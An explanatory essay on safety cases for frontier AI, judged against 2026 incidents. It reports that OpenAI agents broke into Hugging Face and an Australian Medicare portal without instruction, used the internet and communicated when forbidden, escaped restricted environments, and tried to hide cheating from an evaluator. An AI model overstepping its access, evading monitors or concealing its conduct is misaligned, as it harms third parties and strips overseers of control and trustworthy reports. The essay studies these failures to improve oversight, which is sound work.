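Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering company, has compared AI with the machines his colleagues there worked on. Those machines, which included guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, had to work the first time. His colleagues knew exactly what each part should do in every situation that mattered, and understood it well enough to predict its behaviour. They could then check their predictions with many different tests, and a mismatch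 would reveal something they hadn't thought of.

Byrnes thinks advanced AI will need the same discipline and that nobody yet knows how to supply it. An engineer can specify how often a sensor should report and how much error is acceptable. Nobody in 1994 could have specified what Jeff Bezos should do each day to build Amazon, and an AI system able to build such a company would be valuable because nobody would have to specify its actions. A list of things the system must not do, such as break the law, would be easier to write. But developers don't understand their systems well enough to be confident that the systems would obey the list in situations unlike those they were tested in. Byrnes suspects a workable specification would describe the system's motives rather than its actions.

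Some ordinary engineering practice already applies to AI safety measures. Engineers can specify and test a switch that cuts power to a data centre, or an alarm that has to wake the right person at night, without understanding the AI model. But neither is much use if nobody can tell when to act, or if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company.

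The writer starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For example, a developer might claim that the agents in a training run (models that carry out tasks with software tools) will not damage computers outside the company. The smaller claims could be:

- the agents have no connection to the internet
- if an agent finds one, a monitor raises an alarm within minutes
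- whoever receives the alarm is able and willing to stop the run
- an agent can do little lasting damage in the time this takes.

The developer supports each claim with evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out or the times from an unannounced drill. A critic can then see which claim has the weakest support. A list of test scores doesn't allow this, because it doesn't explain why the scores should mean that the run is safe. A safety case also makes the developer responsible for showing that the run is safe, whereas without one critics have to show that it is dangerous.

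Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that AI developers could make for a model's safety: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy although it is capable of harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers can rely on it less as models improve.

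A safety case can fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger, which had existed for decades. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40 percent of the hazards they had listed unresolved. An AI company that has already paid for a training run has at least as much incentive to assume that its model is safe.

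The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why this matters most for very small risks. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 10 percent. The total risk is then about 0.1 percent, a thousand times the stated figure. More testing of the model would hardly change that, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Having reviewers look for mistakes in the argument would help more.

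### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

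The guidelines cover how a company trains and contains a model and how its staff monitor it. The Indian Express lists several of the steps. Developers would check training tasks for errors and penalise models that cheat. They would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide it. They would also store records of what agents did where nobody could alter them. An urgent alarm would call a member of staff and pause the run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, both inside and outside the company.

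By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore writes the safety case, judges it and decides how to act on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, didn't know whether the September plan would be enough, but he wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. Outside readers with the power to reject a case would make it much more convincing. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be outsiders, but they wouldn't clearly have that power.

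### Six tests for a patchwork

A safety case for one training run can't show that a patchwork is adequate, because it covers only one route to catastrophe, and nobody writes a safety case for the whole patchwork. The six tests below are drawn from the arguments so far. They are not an established standard, and no regulator uses them as a set.

| Test | What would pass it | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
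| Coverage of every serious route | A public list of routes, which outsiders have searched for omissions, with a working measure against each | One serious route with no working measure |
| Independence of layers | Layers that rely on different tests, staff and information, and rarely fail together in trials | One wrong result or hidden fact that would disable several layers |
| Evidence that each measure works | Outsiders have tried to defeat the measure and published how often they succeeded | Only its owner's word, or the fact that it exists |
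| Detection before harm is irreversible | Staff notice staged incidents with time to spare | Victims notice first, or the developer finds the incident months later in old records |
| Someone with the power and information to stop | A named person receives the alarm, has the authority to act and has practised | The people who see the problem can't stop it, or the people who can stop it don't hear |
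| Renewal as capabilities grow | Developers show that safeguards are sufficient before each large gain in ability, and wait if they aren't | Safeguards designed for a weaker model, or improved only after an incident |

It is easier to show that a patchwork is inadequate than that it is adequate, because one unguarded route to harm can be enough to make it fail, and nobody can prove that a list of such routes is complete. How strong the evidence has to be also depends on how much remaining risk the target allows.

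A patchwork passes the detection test if people can notice an incident, decide what to do and stop it before the harm becomes irreversible. When thieves copy a model's weights, the loss is irreversible almost at once. An alarm afterwards may help people prepare, but it won't undo the theft, so a patchwork has to rely mainly on preventing it.

To pass the test of whether someone can stop a danger, a patchwork must give that person both power and information, because either is useless alone. California's disaster agency receives incident reports but can't order a shutdown. An official with emergency powers under the FRONTIER Act could order one, but only if they learned of the danger in time.

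Developers need a measure of capability so they know when to review and renew their safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a policy that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability. At the High level, the safeguards have to be ready before release. At the Critical level, they also have to be in place during development.

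In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a broader requirement that companies prove their safeguards sufficient each time models are about to pass an agreed level of general ability. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. A regulator would probably need several measures, because any single one could miss an ability that a model had learned.

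### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers at least twice that summer without being told to. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

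| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| Who first discovered it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| When OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Australia's prime minister, in late September |

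OpenAI's staff had seen warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report states that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

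The agents' activity put an internal server out of service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But it didn't know whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alarm led OpenAI to start an investigation, which connected the attack to OpenAI the next day.

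OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it then went back through its records. The agent had obtained summary health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August and waited about four weeks before reporting it in an email to a public inbox for security tips.

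The Australian agency that runs Medicare opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It told the country's digital intelligence agency the same day and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after someone in a minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute. An official had said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without the government's agreement.

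Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

### Legal duties

No AI law in force clearly required OpenAI to tell either victim. California's SB 53 requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in either case. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The technical report on Hugging Face describes agents that tried to hide their cheating from the test's evaluator, so OpenAI might have had to report that attack.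 The state keeps such reports confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to find out whether OpenAI did.

The EU's duties probably didn't apply to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows California's and Europe's rules, covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. That risk is close to what happened in July, but the framework commits OpenAI to assessing and reducing such risks, not to warning the victim.

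Australia had no compulsory reporting scheme for AI incidents. Its government is considering one, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In October, the government was still reviewing whether the breach had broken existing law.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have shortened the wait in one respect. If the Medicare breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of recognising it, by about 15 August. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and Australia would have depended on American officials to pass it on. OpenAI argued in a policy proposal that it is harder to respond across borders when countries define incidents differently and have different reporting rules (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*).

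### The pauses

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test soon after the alarm on 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. However, it found one more version from the family still running on 29 July.

OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It announced both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

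In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, and OpenAI made repairs before training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions.

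None of the Australian accounts links a pause specifically to the Medicare breach. OpenAI made its own decisions to pause and decided when each pause ended.

### The incidents against the six tests

The two incidents are most relevant to detection, and OpenAI failed that test both times. A victim noticed one attack before OpenAI did, and the other went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for nearly two months. The harm turned out to be limited, but detection came before a catastrophe only because the agents weren't doing anything catastrophic.

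OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is useful but weak evidence because the company improved the monitor after studying that attack. A later case is better evidence. When an agent breached a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By the rule of three, though, OpenAI would need many more such cases to show that detection is reliable.

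Both incidents also fail the test for power and information. OpenAI could have stopped the cybersecurity test in June, but the staff who saw the alarm didn't think they needed to, and the leaders didn't know what the earlier team had seen. Once the company understood the situation on 20 July, it closed the agents' communication channels within hours. In Australia, officials could take their own portal offline, but they had no way to stop the model and heard about the incident months too late.

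OpenAI has since adopted a rule that addresses the June mistake. When a monitor raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outside authorities still can't see the alarm or order the pause.

On independence, the Hugging Face attack is a clear example of common-cause failure. OpenAI was testing its models in an environment that lacked nearly everything that protects its products, including the usual instructions to the model, the system that reviews the model's actions and the monitoring of its reasoning. Most of these safeguards were missing for the same reason, which was how OpenAI had set up the tests. In later trials, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI used the normal ChatGPT instructions and software. OpenAI has to turn some safeguards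 off in such tests to measure a model's full abilities, but a monitor that only watches for an escape could have stayed on.

OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but agents still got out. This is the risk of testing a measure on one generation of models and then relying on it for the next. Outside checks have improved since then but are still not adequate. In a pilot review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

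The evidence on renewal is mixed. The main improvements came after the attack, but passing the test requires making them before a model gains the ability. A better sign is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a problem it found in its own tests.

The incidents confirm that internal use is a serious gap in coverage. They provide no evidence about whether safeguards would stop someone from using a released model to grow a pathogen, or stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. A patchwork could fix everything that went wrong last summer and still include no measures against either threat.

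These incidents may also be unusually easy to learn from, because many of the agents wrote down what they were doing and why, and OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading such reasoning. A system that concealed its aims might not leave such a record.

Two cases are also too few to estimate how often such incidents happen. The public knows of them because one victim noticed an attack and OpenAI then searched its records, which led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. That number depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched as well as on how its agents behaved. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but a developer that has never searched can also report finding nothing.

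Staged incidents would provide fairer comparisons. An outside evaluator could arrange a harmless escape at each developer without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long it took for someone to notice, stop the run and tell the right government. Banks and hospitals already run such exercises. For AI, a regulator would need access to the developers' internal systems, which no American law in force gives it.
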